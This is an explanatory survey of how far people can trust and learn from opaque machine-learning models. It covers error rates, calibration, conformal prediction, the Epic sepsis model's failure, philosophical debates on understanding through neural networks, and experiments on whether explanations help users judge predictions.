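| Ill people among those with negative results | 10 of 9,415 | 100 of 8,650 |

The share of positives that are correct is the test's *positive predictive value*. If *p* is the proportion of people who are ill, then

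positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

The test is the same in both columns, but the share of positive results that are correct differs greatly. Where 1% of people are ill, most positives are false alarms, because the 5% error rate applies to 9,900 healthy people. Where 10% are ill, two positives in three are correct. A doctor could not work out these figures from even a complete account of how the test works, because they depend on how common the illness is among the people tested.

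The predictive value a network needs depends on how people will use its results. Doboszewski and Elder describe a network that was trained on asteroid trails that 11,482 volunteers had helped identify, and then searched the Hubble telescope's archive for more. It found 2,487 new candidates, and astronomers confirmed 1,701 of them, or 68%. That was good enough because the astronomers could check each candidate, but it would be too low for deciding whom to operate on without further tests.

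When a model gives probabilities, people also need to know whether those probabilities are calibrated. Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2021) argue in *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* that developers should report how uncertain a prediction is, to complement explanation. In one example, a breast cancer diagnosis program passes a case to a doctor whenever it estimates more than a 5% chance that its answer is wrong. Overstating the uncertainty wastes the doctor's time, while understating it means some patients get the wrong treatment without a doctor having looked at their case.

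A model can be well calibrated without being useful, though. If 1% of people are ill, a program that assigns everyone a 1% risk is perfectly calibrated, but it can't help anyone decide whom to treat.

### Lists with a guarantee

Another way to express uncertainty is a prediction set, a list of possible answers with a known chance of including the right one. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed conformal prediction, a technique that produces such lists from any model, however opaque.

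Suppose a network gives a probability to each possible diagnosis of a patch of skin. Researchers take 99 patients whose diagnoses are known and whose data was not used in training. Each patient's score is 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the correct diagnosis. The researchers find the 90th lowest score. Suppose it is 0.8. For a new patient, they list every diagnosis that would score 0.8 or less, which means a probability of at least 20%. If the network gives 55% to melanoma, 30% to a harmless mole and 15% to a wart, the list contains melanoma and the mole.

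The guarantee follows from the order of the scores. If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, the score of her correct diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case her list includes the correct diagnosis. The guarantee holds however the network works, but a poor network produces longer and so less helpful lists.

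However, the 90% is an average over all patients. If nine in ten patients had light skin, the lists could include the right diagnosis for 92% of them and only 72% of patients with dark skin, and the average would still be 90%. Researchers can give each group its own guarantee by calculating a separate threshold for it, but they need enough patients from each group to do so.

People can also learn about a model by trying it out. In *Machine Learning, Understanding, and Interaction*, Saint-Germier, Matuszewski and Bevilacqua describe CoMo, a program that lets people teach a phone to play certain sounds when they make certain gestures. The phone's sensors do not record its position in space, so shaking it above your head produces the same data as shaking it below your knees. Users discover such limits by experimenting, and can record new examples or choose different gestures. The researchers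 regard this as a way of understanding the model without relying on an explanation.

CoMo works because it can learn from a few examples and because mistakes do no harm. The researchers acknowledge that deep networks, which need much more data and computing power, are less suited to this kind of interaction. Doctors also can't find a cancer model's limits by making mistakes on patients, though they could experiment on old records.

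### Which error rate applies to one person

An error rate describes a group, and each person belongs to many groups. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among them the reference class problem.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 sixty-year-old women have a certain illness. A model that uses only age gives all 1,000 women a 10% risk. A second model, which also uses family history, gives a 40% risk to the 100 women whose mothers had the illness, of whom 40 are ill, and about 7% to the other 900, of whom 60 are ill. Both models are perfectly calibrated, because each risk matches the share of women in that group who are ill. But a woman whose mother had the illness gets a risk of 10% from the first model and 40% from the second.

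She should probably use the second model, because family history is relevant to her illness. But adding details does not always help. The group of sixty-year-old women with her family history, blood pressure, occupation and postcode may contain only three people, too few for a useful error rate. Somebody has to decide which details matter, and knowing what causes the illness is often the best guide.

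Models also tend to do worst on small groups. Bhatt and colleagues point out that breast cancer is more common in older women, so a dataset may include few young patients, and a model trained on it may make more errors with them. One way to detect this is to train several models in slightly different ways and compare their predictions. If the predictions match for older patients but differ for younger ones, the data probably contain too little information about younger patients. Matching predictions are less informative, since all the models may have learned the same mistake.

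Testing is also a slow way to rule out rare failures. Suppose a hospital tries a model on 300 patients and sees no dangerous errors. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So the hospital can rule out, with 95% confidence, failure rates above about 1%, but not lower ones, and a 1% rate would mean 1,000 failures among 100,000 patients. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, the hospital would need about 30,000 patients without a failure. If only ten of the 300 patients were under 40, the failure rate for that group could still be as high as 26%.

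*Beyond transparency* attributes to Humphreys a related worry that some errors are too rare to affect a model's statistics but serious enough to matter to its reliability. For example, a face-recognition program could identify thousands of suspects correctly but misidentify one innocent person, who is then sent to prison. An average error rate counts that mistake the same as any other, so people who rely on tested performance need to record how serious the errors are as well as how many there are.

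### When conditions change

All these figures describe performance under the conditions in which it was measured. Doboszewski and Elder discuss a network that learned to estimate how much matter a simulated universe contains from the properties of a single galaxy, and was accurate to within about 10%. But networks trained on galaxies from either of two sets of simulations failed on galaxies from the other. Testing on held-out galaxies from the same simulations would not have revealed this. Because the networks were opaque, researchers could not easily tell which differences between the simulations had caused the failure.

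A model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is one of the best-documented cases of failure in use. The American software company Epic developed it with data from three health systems, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays there, about 7% of which involved sepsis. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

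At the alert threshold examined, the model raised an alert in 18% of hospital stays and still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the alerts were correct, so doctors would have had to assess about eight patients with alerts to find one with sepsis. A patient with an alert was less than twice as likely to have sepsis as the average patient.

Conditions at the hospital had also changed. Samuel Finlayson and colleagues reported in 2021 that the hospital had turned off its sepsis alerts in April 2020, when COVID-19 changed the usual link between fever and bacterial infection and caused many false alarms.

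Epic revised the model in 2022. According to the health news site STAT, the company changed the inputs and the definition of when sepsis begins, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it. In 2024 another group at Michigan re-examined the earlier version. When they counted only predictions made before doctors started to respond to a possible infection, the model did about as well as guessing. Its inputs included whether doctors had ordered antibiotics, so some of its apparent success probably came from the doctors' own suspicions.

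This case only partly supports the argument that testing is enough. Independent testing found the problem without explanations of individual predictions, but only after hospitals had adopted the model. The model was a form of logistic regression, which is not especially complicated. It was opaque to the hospitals mainly because Epic kept the details to itself, and publishing them would have let outsiders question the antibiotic input much earlier.

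### Neither an instrument nor an expert

Duede (2022) argues in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that opaque models can't be defended by comparing them to something familiar, such as a microscope or a specialist, as people often do. He still believes scientists can be justified in relying on deep networks.

Duede begins by arguing that a good test score alone does not justify scientists in thinking a network reliable. Developers can often train many networks that do equally well on the same test but behave very differently in use. In many fields, unusual cases are also so varied that even a large test set will miss most of them, and scientists cannot look inside a network to see which cases it will handle badly.

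Instruments give people grounds for trust that networks do not. In a Geiger counter, a radioactive particle frees an electron from a gas, and that electron frees more electrons until there is a measurable charge. This always happens if the voltage is high enough. Users do not need to understand the process, but they need good reason to think it connects the instrument to what it measures. A network's output is the value of a mathematical function, and no such process connects it directly to a patient's disease.

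Duede also considers simulation programs, which he counts as instruments in a broader sense. Scientists trust these programs because they know what principles the programs' procedures are based on and when those principles apply. Developers of a network know how to carry out its calculation but not what principles, if any, the learned function follows.

A physicist may accept a theorem whose proof she can't follow because she has good reason to think that mathematicians have checked it. Duede argues that trusting experts in this way is acceptable only if the trust eventually leads back to someone who can evaluate the evidence. Even if a network had reasons for its outputs, nobody could evaluate them. Methods such as saliency maps only estimate how the output would change with the input, so people still have to guess what the network was responding to.

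He concludes that relying on networks requires a new kind of justification, which may come from studying them experimentally, as scientists study the natural world. He does not work out this justification in detail.

Duede's argument is strong against the view that a comparison with microscopes settles the matter, but weaker against careful use of a model's record in one setting. His main objection to test scores is that later cases may differ from the test cases. A hospital that checks the model every month on a random sample of its own patients will usually find such differences fairly soon, provided it learns the correct diagnoses. Duede accepts that opacity does not matter where people can verify the outputs independently.

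Computational reliabilists also claim more than a good record. *Beyond transparency* defines a reliable system as one that tends to give correct results over an appropriate range of cases. Duede questions how anyone can know what that range is. Durán can answer that experts and repeated tests gradually establish it, as they did for early telescopes, but the conditions under which a network succeeds may have no simple boundary.

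### When knowing the mechanism helps

Doboszewski and Elder think people can rely on opaque methods in astronomy under certain conditions. The training data should cover a wide range of physical possibilities, and researchers should track any bias their choices introduce. They should test the method first on questions they have already answered by other means. On new questions, its results should agree with those of independent methods. Where such checks are available, Doboszewski and Elder see little need for explanations.

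Many medical uses meet conditions like these. If a model predicts who will return to hospital within 30 days, its users can measure its error rate within a couple of months. But a doctor who uses a model to predict a treatment's effects over twenty years cannot wait for the results. Nor can anyone test a model on a disease that has not appeared yet. In these cases, knowing what a model responds to can help people anticipate failures. Someone who knows that a classifier recognises wolves by the snow behind them can predict that it will do badly in summer, even without summer photographs to test it on.

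In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote treats opacity in medical models as a problem when it makes it harder to ensure that a model works in new settings, or harder for clinicians to make good decisions with the model. For example, a doctor who disagrees with a model needs a way to decide which of them is more likely to be wrong. The model's overall accuracy helps, but she can't tell from it whether the model took account of an unusual feature she noticed in this patient.

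It also matters whether anyone checks a result before acting on it. A recent review, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds compelling arguments against letting black-box algorithms act autonomously in medicine, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. A radiologist who gets a warning about a scan can look at it herself. But if a program changes a drug dose on its own, an error may harm the patient before anyone notices it.

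London warns that seeing which factors a model uses can mislead people into treating them as causes. A record of a negative cocaine test may help predict that a patient will return to hospital, but it does not tell a doctor how to prevent this. He is right that choosing a treatment requires knowledge of causes in the patient, but predicting when the model will fail requires knowing what the model depends on, whether or not it causes the disease. A list of inputs is sometimes enough for that, as it could have been with Epic's antibiotic orders.

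## Understanding the world through a model nobody understands, from 2019

A hospital can rely on a well-tested sepsis model without learning why its patients develop sepsis, but scientists usually want to know why as well. Many philosophers think simple models are best for understanding why something happens, because people can see which causes make a difference. Emily Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022, first published online in 2019) argues that people can also understand the world through a neural network whose workings they cannot follow. She thinks the main obstacle is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

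### Sullivan's argument

Sullivan first separates understanding a model from using it to understand something else. In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling published a model of segregated neighbourhoods, which he ran with two kinds of coin on a checkerboard. Each coin stands for a household, and each kind for a race. If more than 70% of a household's neighbours are of the other race, it moves to the nearest empty square. A household with eight neighbours moves if six of them are of the other race (75%) but stays if five are (62.5%). Households keep moving until none has a reason to leave, and the board ends up segregated even though every household was willing to be in a local minority.

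Someone can understand these rules completely and still not know why any real city is segregated. Schelling showed that segregation could arise from individual preferences alone, without racist institutions. Philosophers call this a how-possibly explanation. To explain actual segregation, researchers also need evidence that real households move because of such preferences. They had none in 1971, and the first tests, about twenty years later, gave the model limited support. If institutions had turned out to cause all segregation, the model would have been just as easy to understand but would have explained none of it.

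Sullivan's next premise is that people often do not need to know how a computer carries out a step. The factorial of 4, written 4!, is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24. One program computes it by keeping a running product, which goes from 1 to 2 to 6 to 24. Another treats 4! as 4 × 3!, and 3! as 3 × 2!, and puts off multiplying until it reaches 1. A climate scientist whose model needs factorials has no reason to care which program the computer uses. Sullivan calls this kind of gap in knowledge an implementation black box. Schelling's model has one too, since nobody has to trace the path of a particular coin to see why the board ends up segregated.

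She accepts that if people knew only that some machine turned mixed boards into segregated ones, and nothing about its rule, they could not use it to explain segregation. So she also has to show that deep networks are less obscure than this machine. She points out that developers choose a network's architecture and training method, and that they test it on new cases. They can also use saliency maps to find out roughly what the network responds to. She thinks this is enough for people to start learning about the world from a network, provided they have evidence for the link.

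### Three equally opaque networks

To support this, Sullivan compares three networks that are about equally opaque.

Researchers at Mount Sinai hospital in New York trained the first, Deep Patient, on the medical records of more than 700,000 people. In tests on 76,214 patients and 78 diseases, its predictions were about 15% more accurate than the alternatives. "We can build these models, but we don't know how they work," said Joel Dudley, one of its developers. Deep Patient did well even on schizophrenia, which doctors find hard to predict, but poorly on uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy. The developers suspected this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test does not set a patient apart. If so, the network's predictions partly reflected doctors' decisions to order tests, and researchers cannot assume that the patterns it found have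 much to do with why people fall ill.

The skin-cancer network does better by Sullivan's standard. Dermatologists already have extensive evidence about how a mole's appearance relates to melanoma, and the network classifies moles by their appearance. Sullivan therefore thinks the network can help doctors understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy, at least for white patients, who appear in most of the training photographs.

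Sullivan's last example is a network that Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski trained in 2018 on dating-site photographs of white Americans. Given five photographs each of a gay person and a straight person, it picked out the gay person 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Wang and Kosinski presented this as support for the theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But the network also responded to grooming and to poses in dating profiles, which have nothing to do with those hormones. She adds that much of the other evidence counts against the theory. So people learn almost nothing about the origins of sexual orientation from this network, despite its accuracy.

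Since the networks are equally opaque, Sullivan concludes that the evidence for the link must account for the difference in what people can learn from them. The comparison shows that this evidence matters, but not that opacity is harmless, since people might learn more from both networks if they were less opaque.

### Knowing what a network has learned

Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart made this logical point in a 2022 reply to Sullivan and also rejected the comparison with factorials. A scientist who does not know how a program computes factorials still knows what a factorial is and can state the rule in a line. Nobody can do that for a network that classifies handwritten digits. Even if the images are only 28 pixels square and each pixel is black or white, there are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or about 10²³⁶. People have labelled 70,000 of them in the standard collection. Nobody has a short description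 of what the network computes for the rest, whereas Schelling chose his model's rule himself.

Their main objection is that people cannot establish the link without understanding more about the network. Medical evidence that dark, irregular moles are often cancerous helps connect the skin network with melanoma only if the network responds to darkness and irregularity. If it responded instead to the rulers that dermatologists sometimes place beside suspicious moles, that evidence would be irrelevant. In a real case, the pneumonia model made accurate predictions that reflected something other than the course of the disease. Räz and Beisbart add that theorists do not fully know why deep networks do well on new cases, given that the same networks can memorise thousands of random labels.

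Sullivan partly agrees. In *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem* (Sullivan, 2022), she says that people do need to know the high-level features a model relies on, and thinks existing techniques can identify them. Most of the detail can be left out, as in Fleisher's defence of simplified explanations. The disagreement is then largely about whether the techniques work, and the evidence on that is mixed. Some saliency maps barely depend on what a network has learned, so until someone has tested the method, a map that highlights the mole is weak evidence that the model relies on it.

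Florian Boge's distinction between how a network learns and what it has learned shows why this problem is worse for networks than for simulations. Physicists describe many vibrations with the equation

*x*″ + γ*x*′ + ω²*x* = 0

in which *x* is the displacement, γ reflects the friction and ω sets the frequency. A computer might solve a large set of such equations in more steps than anyone could follow, but physicists would still know what each symbol stood for. A network's weights have no such meaning unless somebody finds one. A person could follow every adjustment during training, and so know how the network learned, without knowing what it had learned about the world.

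Boge expects the difficulty to be greatest when a network sorts data that people haven't labeled. Astronomers who used a network to find four new pulsars knew what they had found because they already had the concept of a pulsar. If a network grouped particle collisions in a way that matched no existing concept, physicists might make a discovery without being able to say what it was.

Good evidence for the link may not be enough either, as Beisbart argues in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*. He discusses a set of 32 networks from 2021 that predicted the weather almost as well as a leading European forecasting model, although their developers had put in hardly any meteorology. Later networks outperformed the conventional models. Beisbart restates such a forecast as an argument:

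1. The temperature, air pressure and other inputs have certain values now.
2. Later values depend on the present ones in the way the network's function *f* specifies.
3. Therefore the later values will be such and such.

Both premises may be true, and a long record of correct forecasts is good evidence for the second. But on most accounts an explanation has to include something like a law, a cause or a mechanism, and nobody knows whether *f* contains one. A conventional weather simulation may also be too long to follow, but meteorologists know that it uses the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and they can cite those equations to explain a storm. With the network, they could be almost certain that a storm was coming but be unable to explain it.

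Someone might reply that a meteorologist can reason with the network by changing the inputs and running it again. Beisbart answers that the understanding would then belong to the person and the computer together, and that this is not the kind of understanding people usually want to know about. This seems a little strict, since physicists also need computers to work out what the Navier–Stokes equations imply. He also answers, more convincingly, that a meteorologist who has learned to anticipate the network's forecasts still cannot say why the storm forms.

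Researchers sometimes find an explanation inside a network. In 2023 Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained one on the orbits of the planets and recovered Newton's law of gravitation from it. But Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out", because they had built in Newton's second and third laws and designed the network to represent forces between pairs of bodies.

These objections are convincing about why something happens, but they do not show that people learn nothing from opaque models. Räz and Beisbart accept that networks can improve people's understanding of which things occur together. They are less convinced by Sullivan's claim that Deep Patient provides how-possibly explanations. Deep Patient shows that schizophrenia can be predicted from medical records, but nobody has identified a possible cause of schizophrenia by running it, whereas Schelling had identified a possible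 cause of segregation.

### Whether the model still adds anything

If the link has to come from outside evidence, the understanding may seem to come from that evidence too. Suppose clinical studies confirmed that certain patterns in medical records reflect the real causes of a disease. Doctors could then learn about the causes from the studies, without the network.

Sullivan has two replies. First, a model still helps explain a phenomenon after the link is established. For example, evidence that households have the mild preferences Schelling assumed does not by itself show that such preferences lead to sharp segregation, and people still need the model to see that. Second, even if models are tools that scientists eventually discard, scientists can use them in the meantime to learn about the world without studying how the models work.

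The reply about Schelling works because people can follow the step from preferences to segregation on the board. The corresponding step in Deep Patient is hidden in its weights. After the imagined clinical studies, doctors could still use the network to combine hundreds of details in one patient's record, which no human could do as well. This would improve their predictions, but their understanding of the disease would come mostly from the studies. Similarly, doctors' knowledge of why a mole is suspicious comes from dermatology, although the skin network may also reveal visual patterns that dermatologists had missed.

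### When mistakes are costly

Sullivan has since given transparency a larger role. In *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* (Sullivan, 2022), she argues that when a wrong conclusion would do more harm, people need stronger evidence connecting the model to the world and more transparency about the inferences the model makes.

The pneumonia model shows the need for better evidence. Sullivan points out that its developers assumed patients with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. This assumption mattered only once a hospital might act on the predictions.

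She also imagines a doctor and a judge using equally opaque models that both take account of a person's postcode. The doctor's patient lives on an old toxic waste site, and the judge's prisoner comes from an area where policing methods lead to more arrests. The patient can reasonably accept "people from your area have more cancer" as an explanation for extra screening. A prisoner refused parole because people from his area are often arrested again can reasonably object that he is not those people. So the judge needs a different kind of explanation, and may have to know more about the model to give it.

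People should demand more evidence before acting when mistakes could do serious harm, but it is less clear that the stakes affect how much anyone understands. A researcher does not understand pneumonia any less once a hospital adopts her model. The prisoner's complaint is mainly that the judge has treated him unfairly, and it would still be valid even if everyone understood the crime figures perfectly. Sullivan's later argument is therefore stronger as advice about when to rely on an explanation than as an account of what understanding is.

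### Where a hypothesis comes from

Eamon Duede had doubted that a good test score alone can justify trust in a network. In 2023 he argued that opacity often does no harm in science because researchers do not need to trust the network's output. He relied on an old distinction between discovery, which is how people come to think of a hypothesis, and justification, which is what gives them good reason to believe it. A chemist who gets an idea from a dream can test it in the laboratory without investigating whether dreams are reliable.

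One of his cases is about mathematical knots, which are closed loops in space. The space around many knots has a natural geometry, called hyperbolic, with a definite volume and other measurable quantities. Mathematicians also describe knots using algebra, which gives each knot a whole number called its signature, σ. They had thought the geometry and algebra might be connected, but had no definite conjecture about how.

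In 2021 Alex Davies and colleagues trained a network to predict a knot's signature from its geometric quantities. It was right about 78% of the time, well above chance, which was good evidence that the signature and the geometry were connected. To find the connection, the researchers measured how sensitive the network's error was to each input. The three inputs that mattered most were λ, a real number, and the real and imaginary parts of μ, a complex number. Both λ and μ describe the geometry close to the knot.

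The mathematicians then took over. They defined a new quantity, the natural slope, as the real part of λ/μ, and conjectured a relation between the slope and the signature. They found knots that broke the conjecture, revised it, and proved that there is a constant *c* such that, for every hyperbolic knot *K*,

|2σ(*K*) − slope(*K*)| ≤ *c* × vol(*K*) / inj(*K*)³

Here vol(*K*) is the volume of the space around the knot, and inj(*K*) measures how narrow that space is at its tightest. The signature is about half the slope, and the theorem limits how far off that estimate can be. The network was wrong about roughly a fifth of all knots, but this casts no doubt on the theorem, because anyone can check the proof without using the network.

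The researchers used the sensitivity measurement to find out what the network relied on, so its opacity might seem to have been a problem after all. Duede replies that they could have got the same information by training networks on different combinations of inputs, without a method for interpreting any of them. That is true, but they still needed the information. From the 78% alone, they would have known that a connection existed but not where to look for it.

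Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly, in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, that scientists can make full use of machine learning in discovery only if experts can grasp the concepts behind its predictions. The knot theorem supports this only in part, because the researchers who proved it had to know which inputs mattered but didn't have to work out what the network did with them.

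In Duede's other case, a network predicted where earthquake aftershocks would occur with an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.583 for the best existing theory. Without looking inside the network, geophysicists compared its predictions with known physical quantities and found that three of them, which they had not thought relevant, accounted for nearly all the variation in the predictions. The improved theory could not be proved, so it had to be justified by its agreement with established physics and with real aftershocks.

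Even critics of Sullivan accept that networks are useful for discovery. But Duede's argument, like Oh's defence of post-hoc explanations, applies only to people who can test a suggestion before they rely on it.

### Imaging black holes

Doboszewski and Elder chose black hole astronomy for their 2026 study partly because astronomers in that field have few ways to test anything. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world to act like one Earth-sized dish with most of its surface missing. Many different images fit the same data, so imaging programs need added assumptions to choose among them, for example that brightness changes smoothly across the image.

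The telescope has photographed two black holes in this way, one in the galaxy M87 and one, Sagittarius A*, at the centre of our own galaxy. The astronomers produced each image by several methods and trusted only the features that were consistent across the methods, such as a bright ring. They disregarded the positions of the brightest spots on the ring because these changed with the method.

Neural networks could make this work much faster. The collaboration did not publish an image from its 2018 data until 2024, and it expects to collect far more data. Under Doboszewski and Elder's conditions for trusting opaque methods, a network could serve as one method among several, checked against the others. This fits both Sullivan's view and the argument from tested reliability. It also suggests that outside checks can be good enough even in a field where they are hard to get.

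A weak link can be a problem even when the method is fairly easy to follow, as with PRIMO, a machine-learning program that doesn't use a deep network. PRIMO learned from 30,720 snapshots of simulated black holes how the coarse features of an image go together with the fine ones. Its developers then used it to make an image of the M87 black hole about twice as sharp as the original. Some of the added detail is finer than the telescope can resolve, so it depends on the simulations, and no independent method can confirm it. Doboszewski and Elder would not draw conclusions from that detail. PRIMO's developers also published a version blurred to the telescope's resolution.

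The simulations of Sagittarius A* provide better evidence for Sullivan's critics. Astronomers compared them with eleven observed properties of the black hole, such as its size and how much its brightness varies. None of the standard simulations matched all eleven. Six less conventional ones seemed to, but when the astronomers ran them for longer, each failed to match at least one property. The astronomers cannot tell whether the cause is missing physics, a faulty measurement or a numerical error.

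They wrote the equations, so they know what the simulations contain in a way that nobody knows what a network contains. But they do not know which assumptions caused the failures. To improve the link between the simulations and the black hole, they will have to understand the simulations better, much as Räz and Beisbart would expect.

### That, how possibly and why

The black hole study is mostly about whether something is true, such as whether there is a ring of a certain size. Opaque models work best on such questions, provided that people can check the answers by tests or independent methods.

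A how-possibly question is harder because the answer has to name a possible cause or mechanism, and an accurate network does not supply one by itself. People can get candidates by finding which inputs the network's predictions depend on, as the mathematicians did with knots. Those candidates are only as reliable as the method used to find them, and they remain possibilities until someone tests them.

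Opaque models can sometimes also help show why something happened. Beisbart discusses a 2020 study by Benedikt Knüsel and Christoph Baumberger of a random forest trained on monthly global temperatures and the factors that warm or cool the Earth. The model reproduced the observed warming only when its inputs included the human contribution, mainly from greenhouse gases. This is evidence that human activity caused at least part of the warming, and researchers could obtain it without tracing the steps of any decision tree in the forest.

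The inference requires that the model captures how temperature really depends on its inputs, and that no other cause changes along with the one the researchers remove. They can be confident that both conditions hold only if they already know a good deal about the climate. Even then, they learn from the model that greenhouse gases made a difference, but they know from physics how these gases trap heat.

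Where people lack such background knowledge, the same experiment can mislead them. Doctors tend to order some blood tests when they already suspect a disease, so deleting one from a patient's record might lower the risk of disease that Deep Patient predicts for her, even though cancelling the test would not make her healthier.

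## Experiments on whether explanations help people judge predictions

People who argue about what users could learn from an opaque model tend to assume that the user is careful and has plenty of time. Researchers have tested how real users behave by giving crowd workers and doctors a model's predictions, with and without explanations.

### What to measure

An explanation may help someone predict what the model will do with a new case, which researchers call simulating the model. It may help them decide when to follow the model and when to overrule it. It may also do neither and only make them feel that they understand the model. A questionnaire about trust will not distinguish between these effects.

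Experimenters need to measure separately how often people accept correct answers and how often they reject wrong ones. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right 84% of the time. People who see only its answers accept 95% of the correct ones and 50% of the wrong ones, so their accuracy is 0.84 × 0.95 + 0.16 × 0.50, or 87.8%. With a persuasive explanation, they accept 97% of the correct answers and 60% of the wrong ones, so their accuracy is 0.84 × 0.97 + 0.16 × 0.40, or 87.9%. Overall accuracy barely changes, although people now catch only 40% of the model's errors instead of 50%.

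The model's own accuracy also matters, because if it is more accurate than its users, anything that makes them copy it will raise their scores. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight earlier studies of explanations, and in each one the model alone did better than the people it was helping. In one, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were 51% accurate alone and 75% accurate with help, while the model alone was 87% accurate.

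### A model people could read

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 people in total estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model had either two or eight inputs, and only some people could see its weights. Both versions gave the same rounded predictions for nearly all the test apartments, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

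The two-input version started with a constant and added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw these weights were the best at predicting the model's output. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-input version with its weights hidden. On ordinary apartments, people in every group would have done better on average by copying the model.

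To test whether people would notice a mistake, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the prediction, making it far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this error less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American median, had the same result.

The researchers suspected that the weights distracted people from the apartment itself. In another experiment, they told some of the 800 participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. For those participants, seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference.

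The participants were lay people paid a small flat fee to work with one simple model, so doctors or bank staff might behave differently. The researchers themselves also benefited from transparency, because they could tell which apartments the model would misprice by reading its weights and seeing how much each bathroom added to the predicted price. Caruana's team found the misleading patterns in the pneumonia data in much the same way. Readable models seem to help specialists who are looking for faults more than users who have a dozen cases to get through.

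### Highlighted words and heat maps

Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations could make people and a model more accurate together than either was alone. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers, paid them extra for accuracy, and chose test cases on which the model was about as accurate as people. The tasks were to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive and to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some participants saw only the model's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as the words LIME identified as important.

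People working with the model did better than either people or the model alone on every task, but adding explanations did not significantly improve on showing just the model's answer and its confidence. Explanations written by a human expert did not help either. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could easily spot the model's mistakes there.

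The researchers also tried highlighting the evidence for the opposite answer whenever the model's confidence was low. People agreed with the model less in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve.

Doctors have more relevant knowledge than crowd workers, so they might get more from an explanation. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023) with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. In some cases they received advice from a reasonably accurate model, and in others from one the researchers had deliberately biased. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps showing which areas of the X-ray the model had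 used.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that gave any patient aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. Its heat maps highlighted bone, which reveals age, instead of the lungs. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had considered these explanations obvious and expected clinicians to notice something was wrong.

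The table lists the results alongside those for the beer reviews and those from an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. The neurosurgeon results come from a review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026).

| Task | Accuracy without the model | With its prediction | With its prediction and an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 82% | 89% | 88% |
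| Brain scans | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Respiratory failure, ordinary model | 73.0% | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Respiratory failure, biased model | 73.0% | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased models lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by about 11 percentage points, mainly through diagnoses of illnesses that patients did not have. Heat maps recovered about two of those points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 2.7 to a gain of 7.2. They may therefore have helped modestly, but even a gain of 7.2 points would not have made up for the full loss. The study was an online survey, and clinicians might be more careful with real patients.

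A heat map that highlights the spine should worry a doctor, but she has to work out that the model is estimating age. "This model predicts pneumonia in everyone over 80" would be a much better explanation, but the experiment did not test one like it.

### Pooling the experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. People with a model's help did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with help beat about 74% of those without it. But people and models together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23). Neither explanations nor displays of the model's confidence made a significant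 difference.

What did matter was whether the person or the model was better at the task. One of the studies used the same design for three tasks, including these two:

| Task | Person alone | Model alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when a model is wrong about it. If so, someone overseeing a bird classifier benefits more from knowing about birds than from an explanation of how the classifier works.

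Most of these experiments used older systems, often small classifiers that could only choose from a fixed list of answers. The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers 420 papers. They used AI agents to find the studies and extract the data. People with AI help again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) and again did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35), though only 54 experiments allowed the second comparison.

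This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. The researchers call this finding exploratory, because experiments with explanations may differ in many ways from those without. It also does not show that people judged the advice better. On decision tasks the AI was usually more accurate than the people, so explanations would have produced the same result if they had only led more people to agree with it.

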